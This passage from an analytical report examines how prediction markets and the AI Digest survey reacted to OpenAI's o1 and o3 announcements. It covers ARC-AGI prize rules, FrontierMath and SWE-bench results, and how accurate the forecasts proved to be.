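Polymarket ran a similar contract every month. The earliest dated price available is from 3 January 2025, 113 days after the launch, when Mousterou (2025) noted that Gemini was at 83% and ChatGPT at 13% to lead at the end of that month. Someone could still reconstruct the September prices from the trades on the blockchain, but those prices may not be very informative. Struct, a website that displays Polymarket trades, lists only 505 traders and $243,000 of volume for the December contract on ChatGPT, whereas Polymarket's contracts on the US presidential election had drawn $910 million by mid-September.

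Even a busy market might have reacted little to o1, because Arena voters didn't particularly favour reasoning models. On 5 December, the day OpenAI released the full o1, the company's ordinary chat model, ChatGPT-4o, led the Arena with a score of 1366, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024). A trader's chronology in Manifold's *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position* shows that Google took first place a day later with an experimental Gemini model and kept it into the new year. Under the rules of Polymarket's December contract, o1 would count as a ChatGPT model, but the last recorded trades priced ChatGPT at a tenth of a cent.

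### Had forecasters already heard?

Rumours may also explain a muted reaction. Reports of an OpenAI breakthrough called Q* had circulated since November 2023, and later ones used the name Strawberry. Anyone who believed them could have raised their forecasts months before o1 launched.

The rumours could explain a flat line only if forecasters were already very sure that the method worked. If a milestone has a 40% chance with the rumoured method and a 10% chance without it, the launch raises the forecast by only 3 percentage points for someone who was already 90% sure that the method works, but by 15 for someone who was 50% sure. The rumours were also more about whether the method existed than about its scores, so even forecasters who were sure of it had something to learn on 12 September.

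Reactions at the time were mixed. On launch day, Jason Rute wrote in a chat thread among people working on computer-checked mathematics that the approach closely resembled methods that already worked for formal proofs (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*). Rute still found it exciting and thought the AIME score was high compared with earlier models. Understanding AI's reviewer ranked o1 "head and shoulders above every other LLM" in *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* and had trouble inventing puzzles that it couldn't solve. The Astral Codex Ten author's first guess about the mathematics market also suggests that not everyone had taken Strawberry for granted.

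There is little sign that the rumours drew many forecasters to Metaculus either. On 20 August, three weeks before the launch, Metaculus opened *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks* (2024), a question on when the media would report that OpenAI believed it had "human-level reasoners". The available copy shows one forecaster and a median of late January 2025.

A proper test would check whether forecasts rose in the months when the rumours spread and then stayed flat at launch. The daily history of the weak AGI question could show this pattern, though other models released in those ten months would make it harder to see. Until someone checks, it is reasonable to guess that some well-informed forecasters had already accounted for the news, but whether the crowd had done so is untested.

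### Had scaling hit a wall?

By November the debate had shifted to whether AI progress was slowing down. For years, companies had improved their models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text, and many people now suspected that this was bringing smaller and smaller gains. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) recall "a lot of discussion about whether AI scaling was hitting a wall". This discussion prompted them to set up the AI Digest survey, which opened on 30 November.

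o1 gave people a reason to reject the conclusion even if they accepted the premise. Pre-training might be slowing, but OpenAI had shown that scores also rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. ARC Prize's reply to this, back in September, was that steady gains which need exponentially more computation look much like brute-force search. ARC Prize estimated that solving its puzzles by generating programs in bulk would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. It expected models like o1 to do well where they could reuse familiar patterns of reasoning, and to struggle where they had to invent new ones.

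The benchmark scores that the survey showed to respondents gave them little reason to think that o1 was the start of something new. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, o1-preview scored 0.60 and the newest Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61, though o1-preview cost about $600 to run and Claude cost $1,300. On FrontierMath, o1-preview solved 1% of the problems in a preliminary test, while Claude and Gemini each solved 2%. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Binksmith and colleagues gave the best score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1.

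Later measurements help explain why the slowdown seemed believable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 of March 2023 at 126.2 and the GPT-4o of November 2024 at 129.4. OpenAI's main chat model had gained about 3 points in 20 months, less than the margin of error on either score. Other companies' ordinary models kept improving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rose from 130.0 to 134.3 between its June and October versions. In July 2026, Wiblin observed in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that people had kept predicting, for one reason or another, that progress would hit a wall, and that it never had.

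### When did progress speed up?

Progress on the index sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI has given two dates for the change. Its earlier analysis put the change in April 2024, five months before o1, and estimated that the best score went from rising by about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI warned that the scores from before 2023, which help determine the slower rate, were very uncertain. Its newer analysis starts the fast period in September 2024 and finds that the frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

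The newer analysis fits a separate trend line to reasoning models. That line has to start with the first reasoning model, so the September date is partly a result of the method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this approach against seven other curves by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions for later models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three measures: the index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

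The three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. *General capability* raises a more basic objection, that a point on such an index has no fixed meaning. As with IQ, the modelling assumptions determine how far apart two scores are, so an apparent speed-up may partly reflect the scale. There is good evidence of faster progress on tasks like those in the benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about AI ability in general.

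Forecasters in the autumn of 2024 could have seen the initial jump but could not have measured the faster trend that followed. On an index that Epoch AI built later, o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside o1-preview, raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6 in a day, more than a year's progress at the older rate. Only two reasoning models released by the end of the year, o1-mini and the full o1, set records on that index, and Epoch AI's tests need at least four or five data points. The fourth record-setting reasoning model was o3, in April 2025.

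Forecasters could still have expected more gains like o1's, but the survey suggests that most underestimated them in mathematics. Respondents forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Among those who answered before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast was below the 24% that Binksmith and colleagues provisionally credited to o3 in December 2024.

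## What happened to ARC-AGI forecasts after o3?

On 20 December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Several forecasting questions were about whether or when an AI would reach 85%, but o3's score didn't settle the two main ones on Manifold, because one had a cost limit and the other covered only open-source entries to a contest. At least one trader lost mana by buying before checking the rules. In 2025, Manifold traders overestimated how well the contest's entrants would do. In mid-2026, they gave only about even odds to a result that four teams later achieved.

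### How the puzzles and the prize work

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the correct output for a new grid. Contest entrants get two tries at each grid, and a try counts only if every cell is right.

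ARC Prize uses three sets of puzzles for testing:

- Anyone can download the public set, so AI companies may have trained on it. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public evaluation puzzles, plus a separate public training set.
- ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private set, but uses it to test commercial models over the internet, so the companies' servers receive the puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 has 100 of these.
- The private set is only for the contest, where programs run offline and nothing can leak out.

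People mixed up these sets from the start. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a social media thread that, a week after ARC Prize announced its contest, shocked many people working on the puzzles. According to the thread, Ryan Greenblatt had used GPT-4o to score 51% on the "test set". ARC Prize later credited his method with 43%.

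In the first contest, from June to November 2024, the first team to score 85% on the private set would have won the $600,000 Grand Prize. Mitchell wasn't sure why ARC Prize chose 85%, but linked it to the 84% in an earlier New York University study. ARC Prize said 85% is high enough to count the test as solved and low enough to allow for flaws in it.

Entrants also had to publish their code and run it on the contest's hardware without internet access. They therefore couldn't use GPT, Claude or o3, which their makers offer only as online services. ARC Prize valued the computing allowance at about $50 in 2025, double that of 2024.

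ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for systems that did not meet these rules. It allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of computing, used the semi-private puzzles, and offered no Grand Prize.

By late 2024, the top scores on the ARC Prize contest and ARC-AGI-Pub leaderboards were similar. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best contest score had risen from 33% to 55.5% in six months, and that ARC-AGI-Pub entries, with about 1,000 times the computing budget, had kept pace. On 18 December, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) listed the ARC-AGI-Pub record as 53.6%. OpenAI announced o3 two days later.

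### What o3 scored

| Puzzles | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public (400) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The o3 run that scored 75.7% stayed within the $10,000 limit and beat the record set two days earlier by 22 percentage points. The run that scored 87.5% used about 172 times as much computation and would have cost $456,000 at o3-pro prices, or 46 times the limit.

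ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough, but noted that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

The o3 preview could not have won the Grand Prize with any score, because it ran only on OpenAI's servers. Even the cheaper run would have cost roughly 60 times as much per puzzle as the 2025 contest allowed.

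### Three questions about 85%

Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49% in a capture from 16 December 2024, four days before OpenAI announced o3. It had 202 traders and a trading volume of 370,000 mana, far more than most questions on the subject. It required a score of 85% on the private set, and its creator promised to keep that threshold even if Chollet changed the prize's requirements.

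The traders' comments suggest that they based their forecasts on open methods. One trader, who had bought YES at 54%, pointed to test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's own examples before the model answers. In a November 2024 paper, a fairly small model scored 53% on the public puzzles with this technique, and 61.9% when it was combined with another method. Another trader reminded the others that the prize excluded closed models.

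Greenblatt wanted a market without that exclusion. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* allowed any commercial model but kept a cost limit roughly in line with ARC Prize's $10,000. Greenblatt promised to use the date someone first reported a result, so a score from an unreleased model could count. The question had a separate branch for each deadline, the first at the end of 2024.

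o3 came very close to settling that first branch. Its cheaper run scored 82.8% on the public set, about nine puzzles short of the 340 it needed. At $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize used, the run's 111 million tokens come to about $8,900. (ARC Prize's table lists $66,772, which doesn't fit its own price and token count.) The expensive run passed easily with 91.5%, but at the same price it would have cost $760,000. The branch resolved No.

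On 3 January 2025, two weeks after OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast on Metaculus' question *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* was 13 July 2025. The middle 50% of the forecast distribution ran from February 2025 to February 2026. If forecasters had thought that o3's score of 87.5% counted, the median should have been 20 December 2024.

That median is not very informative because only 11 people had made a forecast. Under Metaculus's usual weighting, the three newest forecasts would carry half the total weight. The combined forecast also gave a 1.9% probability to dates before October 2024, which had already passed, so some of the 11 had probably not updated their forecasts for months.

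| Question | Puzzles | Cost limit | Commercial models allowed? | Did o3 settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Grand Prize by end of 2025 | Private | Contest hardware | No | No |
| Manifold, Greenblatt's question, 2024 branch | Public | About $10,000 | Yes | No, it cost too much |
| Metaculus, date of 85% | Title doesn't specify | Title doesn't specify | Title doesn't specify | Forecasters didn't treat it as settled |

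### How did prices react on the day?

The recoverable captures include no prices from the hours after the announcement, so the size of the first reaction on Manifold is unknown. The best evidence of it is a comment on Greenblatt's question. Around the time of the announcement, a trader sold 477 mana of YES on the 2024 branch, noted how close the 83% had come, and complained of "the mana punishment for trading too fast before reading the fine print". This trader evidently bought YES on the news, then discovered the cost limit. The price of that branch probably jumped and fell back within days, but a single comment can't show how far.

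This would be a reversal without anyone changing their mind about AI. The trader was right that o3 could score above 85% on the public set, but hadn't checked the cost limit. A chart alone would make this look like an overreaction to o3's abilities.

Traders had less reason to push up the Grand Prize market, since o3 could not enter the contest. It could still help entrants indirectly, because they might copy its methods or train small open models on a large model's output, as one trader had already pointed out. ARC Prize's post about o3 also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could now score 81% on the private set, which mattered more to this market than o3's own score. No single entry had come close to 81%, but the result suggested that open methods together could already solve most of the puzzles.

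The same post included ARC Prize's plan to launch a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, alongside its 2025 contest, which was bad news for anyone holding YES. Traders had some warning, because by 16 December a commenter had called a switch to harder puzzles unfair to people who had worked on solutions.

### A weaker o3 and harder puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025. According to eWeek, it has 1,000 public training puzzles and public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize chose puzzles of similar difficulty for the three evaluation sets so that scores would be comparable. At least two people had solved each puzzle in two attempts or fewer.

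In April, OpenAI released o3 to the public, and ARC Prize tested it on both sets:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | Not tested |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | Not tested |
| Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% | Under 3% |
| Released o3, low reasoning | 41% | Under 3% |

The released o3 scored no higher on ARC-AGI-1 than the best ARC-AGI-Pub entry from before the announcement. It was a different model from the preview and used less computation, and we can't tell from these results how much each difference contributed to its lower score. In December, ARC Prize had guessed that the preview might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large compute budget, and the released model scored far below that.

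Traders on Greenblatt's question still seemed confident. In a capture from June 2025, they gave a 91% chance that a model would score 85% on the old public set by the end of the year. Any new model in the following six months would count, so it didn't have to be the released o3. By 29 October, the price had fallen to 82%. If the chance of success were the same each week, the passing of time alone would have lowered the price to roughly 50%, which suggests traders had become much more confident. But only about 1,000 mana was traded in those four months, so the price may have been out of date.

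### Why did the Grand Prize market fall?

The market on the Grand Prize by the end of 2025 fell steadily over the year. It was at 20% in a June capture and 12% on 29 October, and an undated copy from late in the year shows 7%. Here is how those prices compare with deadline decay alone, starting from 16 December 2024:

| Date | Price | Price if only time had passed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | 49% | 49% |
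| June 2025 | 20% | About 30% |
| 29 October 2025 | 12% | 11% |

By October, the price was almost exactly where it would have been if nothing had happened since before o3. The model had shown that language models could solve most of the old puzzles, which should have raised the chance of a Yes. But the 2025 contest scored entries only on ARC-AGI-2. The market's title had gained the words "v1, 2024 dataset", so a Yes now required 85% on a private set that the contest no longer used.

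Given that rule, 12% looks too high. Much of the fall from 49% was due to the passing of time, and the change of puzzles could have justified an even steeper drop, so the fall was not an overreaction to disappointing news about AI.

A market with a later deadline shows a similar pattern. An archived copy from February 2025 puts the chance of someone claiming the prize by the end of 2026 at 55%, though that price may be slightly older than the copy. By 29 October the chance had fallen to 32%, and the approaching deadline alone would have lowered it to about 38%. The harder puzzles seem to have lowered it by a few more points at most.

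Manifold also had a question tied to the new puzzles, *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* It was at 12% in June and 8% in September. One trader bought 500 mana of YES while asking whether the prize now required passing 85% on ARC-AGI-2. It did, and the trader called that "crap". In June, the two Grand Prize markets were 8 points apart, despite nearly identical titles and the same deadline, because they referred to different puzzles.

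### Betting on the 2025 contest

Another Manifold question, *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score &gt;=50% in 2025?*, asked whether the winning score in the 2025 contest would be at least 50%. The market was at 17% in July. Earlier offers to bet NO at 50% and 60% suggest that it had once been much higher.

In its comments, traders worked out the rules after they had bet. The title seemed to cover the best score by any AI, but the description referred to the contest's Top Score Prize. One trader, who had bet NO based on the broader reading, asked whether a commercial lab's score would count. Others checked the contest page and concluded that only open-source entries using about $50 of computing would count. The title later changed to "prize winning score".

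The price had fallen to 6% by 29 October, five days before submissions closed, and the market resolved No on 5 December. ARC Prize (2025) announced a winning score of 24.03%, by the team NVARC, at 20 cents per puzzle. An archived copy of the contest leaderboard shows another team, Giotto.ai, in first place with 27.08%, but Giotto.ai is not on the list of winners. That leaderboard used the semi-private puzzles, and teams had to publish their code before receiving a score on the private ones.

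Other forecasts of the winning score varied in quality:

- On Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), 17 forecasters gave 54% to the correct range of 20% to 30%, and only 4% to a score of 45% or more.
- Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) asked about the contest leaderboard at the end of August. Its 124 forecasters had a median of 24%, with the middle half between 22% and 26.7%.
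- Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* had an expected score of 41.5% in an undated copy from before the results. It gave the correct range only 23%.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open had an advantage because they could forecast until submissions closed, when the leaderboard already showed most of the answer. The Metaculus forecast deserves more credit because it closed on 1 August, but its horizon was only a month.

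Manifold's own prices were inconsistent. In its market on the exact score, the ranges from 50% upwards had a combined probability of about 25%, but the yes-or-no market on a score of at least 50%, on the same page, stood at 16%. Both markets referred to the same prize, so a trader could have profited from the gap whatever the winning score was.

Commercial models did much better than the contest's winner. By 5 December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. A company called Poetiq had raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, at about $30 per puzzle, almost 40 times the cost of using the model alone. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's system has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, fixes any errors and combines the results of several independent runs.

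An AI therefore passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, at about 150 times the winning entry's cost per puzzle. Traders who correctly expected this still lost if they had bought YES on the prize-winning score. A more loosely worded Manifold question, on whether a language model would have a reported score above 50% "on ARC" in 2025, went from 85% in one undated copy to 99% in another.

Some traders overestimated the technology itself. One, who admitted to having been "owned", recalled that a linked market had climbed above 50% before the launch of GPT-5, which then scored worse than hoped.

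The commercial scores may also overstate how well these models handle unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 matched the puzzles' colours to the correct numbers, although the test had given it only grids of numbers, with no mention of colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, argues that such models still reason well only in areas their training covers. This doesn't affect how a question about scores resolves, but it affects what we can infer from the answer about progress towards general intelligence.

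### The 2026 prize

In December 2025, the best contest score was still 24%, against a threshold of 85%. ARC Prize thought reaching 85% was now mainly an engineering problem, but that doing it cheaply still needed new ideas.

Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* was at 46% in February 2026 and 45% in June. Traders had grown somewhat more optimistic, since the approaching deadline alone would have lowered the price to about 32%. One account, marked with a robot icon, bet NO with about eight months to go. It put the chance at 12%, citing the 61-point gap and noting that even the best commercial model scored only about 77%.

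The other markets on this question had few traders, and their probabilities differed widely. One put the chance that someone would win the prize in 2025 or 2026 at 46%. Another, *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, put it at 25%.

Between February and June, ARC Prize made rule changes that should have mattered a great deal. In March, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announced that the contest would be the last official one with these puzzles, and that the Grand Prize would therefore go to the top score, with no minimum. A separate bonus would reward a score of 85%. A later version of the rules awards the Grand Prize to the best written account of a solution, also with no minimum score.

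The Manifold market had a clause for such changes. If ARC Prize altered the threshold, the market's resolution would depend on "the first public, binding commitment to pay out" the Grand Prize, or on an actual payout. Read literally, the March announcement was such a commitment, and the price of YES should have risen close to 100%. Some doubt was reasonable because the market's main rule still required a score of 85%, and its author might have insisted on that. But a price of 45% three months later suggests that most traders had either missed the change or thought it didn't count. The robot account didn't mention the change in its argument.

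ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chen also received the Grand Prize. The market should therefore resolve Yes under either reading of its rules.

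A single Yes resolution doesn't prove that 45% was a bad forecast, but four teams passed the threshold and the winner cleared it by 6 points, so the result wasn't luck. The argument for 12% relied on the previous winner's score of 24% as a measure of what open systems could do in 2026, even though the free models available to entrants were improving quickly.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system built by one of the top teams. The team started with an open-source Qwen language model with 176 billion parameters. To fit it on the contest's four graphics cards, they removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. Several copies of the model then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent checked and revised their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest leaderboard in a twelve-hour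 run. Submissions closed on 2 November, so anyone who looked at the leaderboard in the following month could see at least one entry above 85%.

### Where the scores stand now

ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. At the end of 2025, the best commercial system led the contest's winner by 30 points on ARC-AGI-2. A year later the lead was less than 5 points, though the two systems' scores come from different sets of puzzles.

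ARC Prize had already moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game to find out its rules and goal. When the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. ARC Prize now plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027.

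The best ARC-AGI-3 score now depends on the software around the model. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies, it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The best contest entry scored 72.56%, and the Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. A forecasting question on whether any AI has reached 85% would resolve Yes if it counted scores achieved with the adapter, and No if it counted only those from the standard setup.

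## Did o3 make forecasts of other benchmarks more accurate?

The announcement of o3 made forecasts more accurate for mathematics, but probably not for software engineering. The best evidence is the AI Digest survey, in which people predicted in the winter of 2024–25 what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 three weeks after the survey opened. On FrontierMath, people who answered before the announcement expected a best score of about 10%, and people who answered after it expected about 50%. The actual best score was 40.7%.

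### Who answered the survey

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith and colleagues recruited people through social media, a mailing list and their own networks, and kept 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. The respondents already took fast AI progress seriously, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what the public or most AI researchers expected.

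AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, published a leaderboard of 413 people in its post *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Of them, 138 answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 after.

The two groups are made up of different people, so a gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Some well-known AI forecasters shared their answers publicly, and Binksmith and colleagues think some of the forecasters' followers then took the survey. If those followers mostly arrived in January, the later group would have differed from the earlier one even without o3.

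The survey also changed after the announcement, because the organisers updated the best current score shown next to each benchmark question. Later respondents therefore saw o3's results even if they had missed the news.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score before o3 | o3's announced score | Median forecast, all respondents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
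| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real problems in Python software | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from hacking contests | 35% | None | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | 7 machine-learning engineering tasks | 0.61 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the model starts with and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, so a model that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

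The combined medians make the FrontierMath forecast look better than it was. Epoch AI puts the median of the earlier group, a third of the respondents, about 30 points below the outcome and the later group's about 10 points above it. These errors happened to offset each other, so the combined median was within a point of the outcome. If the survey had closed on 19 December, its forecast for the end of 2025 would have been about 10%, less than half the score OpenAI reported the next day.

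### Where the 24% came from

OpenAI's chart showed two results for o3 on FrontierMath, about 8% and about 25%, but didn't give the cost of either. The survey excluded any score if the computation cost more than a human's wages for the same work, so it was unclear from the chart whether either result counted.

In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a market that copied the survey question, the organisers explained how they dealt with this. They guessed that o3 had cost about $7 per problem to reach 8% and $1,200 to reach 25%, and that people would need $200 (roughly four hours of a graduate student's time) and $1,000 for the same scores. On these figures, o3 is much cheaper than people at 8% and slightly more expensive at 25%. If both costs grow exponentially between those scores, they are equal at about 24%.

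An earlier version of the same calculation put o3's costs at $20 and $10,000, which gave 16%. The organisers revised it after rereading a remark by an Epoch AI employee about OpenAI's spending. The reference score that later respondents saw therefore depended on a guess about prices, and would have been a third lower under the earlier guess.

Other question writers avoided the issue. A clarification to Manifold's *Will an AI achieve &gt;85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* (2024), added the day after the announcement, said that models could use any amount of computation.

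### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, the benchmark on which it set the record. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the problems and solutions for all but a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch AI was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would receive only its questions.

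Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before launching FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The Decoder reported that the connection became public on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its record. Even then, Epoch AI didn't say who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

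Access to the solutions would have allowed OpenAI to train o3 on them, but nothing in the record shows that it did. One way to check was to test o3 on the holdout set, which contained problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. In Manifold's *Will o3 perform as well on the FrontierMath holdout dataset*, traders bet on whether o3 would score between 20% and 30% on those problems. The price on 16 March 2025 was 59%. That was high, because even a model with a true success rate of exactly 25% would score in that range on 50 problems only about two-thirds of the time, and the market would also resolve No if OpenAI refused the test. There were only 38 traders, but they apparently had little suspicion that OpenAI had cheated.

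o3's best score in Epoch AI's own tests was about 18.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several innocent explanations for such gaps. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computation per problem. It also tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The released o3 also differed from the model OpenAI showed in December.

### Did the later group overreact?

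Epoch AI thinks that forecasters read slightly too much into o3. The person who wrote up the results for Epoch admits to the same mistake, having publicly predicted in May 2025 that the best score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. Part of the argument was that about a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle both would score around 75%. In practice, a problem's level didn't determine whether AI could solve it. Models sometimes guessed the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument, without fully solving it.

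The change in measurement may explain much of the overshoot, though. Later respondents saw a starting score of 24% from OpenAI's tests, but the organisers settled the question with Epoch AI's stricter ones. The later group expected the score to roughly double within a year, which would take it from 24% to about 48%. Doubling the 18.7% that Epoch AI measured would instead give 37%, within 4 points of the outcome. The later group may therefore have judged the pace of AI progress well but started from too high a score.

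Errors in the benchmark also make these forecasts harder to judge. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of these errors were probably real. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version released in June, which addressed errors in 42% of problems. If a third of the original problems were impossible to get right, a score of 40.7% meant solving about 61% of the sound ones. The survey asked about the published score, so the later group's forecast was still too high, but its members may have underestimated what models could do.

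### FrontierMath forecasts during 2025

Expectations kept rising after the survey closed. On 18 January, traders on Manifold's copy of the question gave an 89% chance to the top range, "30 - 100%". The ranges predated o3, so all the others covered scores below 30%. Manifold then opened a version with finer ranges at the top.

On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini with a reported FrontierMath score of 32%. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve &gt;30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved Yes the same day. Three weeks later, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, with the middle half of the distribution between 52% and 78.5%.

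Expectations had fallen slightly by July, when Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, which had its own, looser rules, implied an average of 55.1%. By October, expectations were much lower.

| Date | Forecast by | Expected best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 December 2024 | AI Digest survey | About 10% |
| 20 December to 20 January | AI Digest survey | About 50% |
| 12 February 2025 | Manifold, 14 traders | Between 50% and 65% |
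| 22 February 2025 | Metaculus, 15 forecasters | 66% |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold, 44 traders | 55% |
| 29 October 2025 | Manifold, 113 traders | Below 35% |

After the first reaction to o3, forecasts therefore kept rising for about two months, then fell below the eventual outcome. In late October, traders gave only a 9% chance to the correct range, 40% to 45%. Most of these crowds were tiny and their questions differed, so the exact sizes of the swings mean little. But all three forecasts from February to July were above 50%, which was too high.

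The pessimism in October had a good basis. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that no model had scored above 29% in a single run, though 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. Nine months earlier, Manifold had paid out on a model reaching 30%. Traders argued at length about whether OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini should count. One thought a company's own figures were worthless because it has every reason to inflate them. Another replied that the 32% was a real result for a system that used far more computation than Epoch AI allowed.

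Some of the boldest bets may have been impossible to win. On 5 March 2025, Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* stood at 31%; it later resolved No. Traders had discussed errors in the problem set but assumed that only about 10% of the problems were faulty. In fact, a third had fatal errors, so even a perfect mathematician would have scored below 70%. One trader had bought YES partly because a Polymarket contract looked encouraging, so prices on different platforms were not independent evidence.

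### SWE-bench Verified

Respondents' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, 7 points above the actual result of 81%, and the o3 announcement probably made the error larger. The organisers charted the forecasts made before and after the announcement but did not state the median of either group. Binksmith and colleagues report that people were generally more bullish afterwards, and a combined median always lies between those of the two groups, so the later group's median was probably at least 88%. The earlier group was therefore probably more accurate, unless its median was below 74%.

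A median that low is possible, since the earlier respondents started from a best score of 55%. But forecasters could be too optimistic even before they had seen o3. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before o3 was announced. She later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

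As with FrontierMath, the announced o3 score was not comparable with the outcome. According to Binksmith and colleagues, the 71.7% came from giving o3 five attempts at each problem and counting the best one. They excluded it because a programmer fixing a real bug can't check each attempt against the hidden tests. The best eligible score that December was 62%. A forecaster who added 16 points to 71.7% for a year of progress would have predicted 88%. Starting from 62% would have given 78%, much closer to the 80.9% that models reached.

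Respondents gave sensible reasons for their high forecasts: reasoning models are well suited to programming, AI companies were working hard on this benchmark in particular, and scores on many tests climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI agrees with these reasons and finds it slightly puzzling that the score didn't rise further. Even counting every problem that any model solved at least once in its tests, the total is only 87%, just below the survey's median forecast for a single model.

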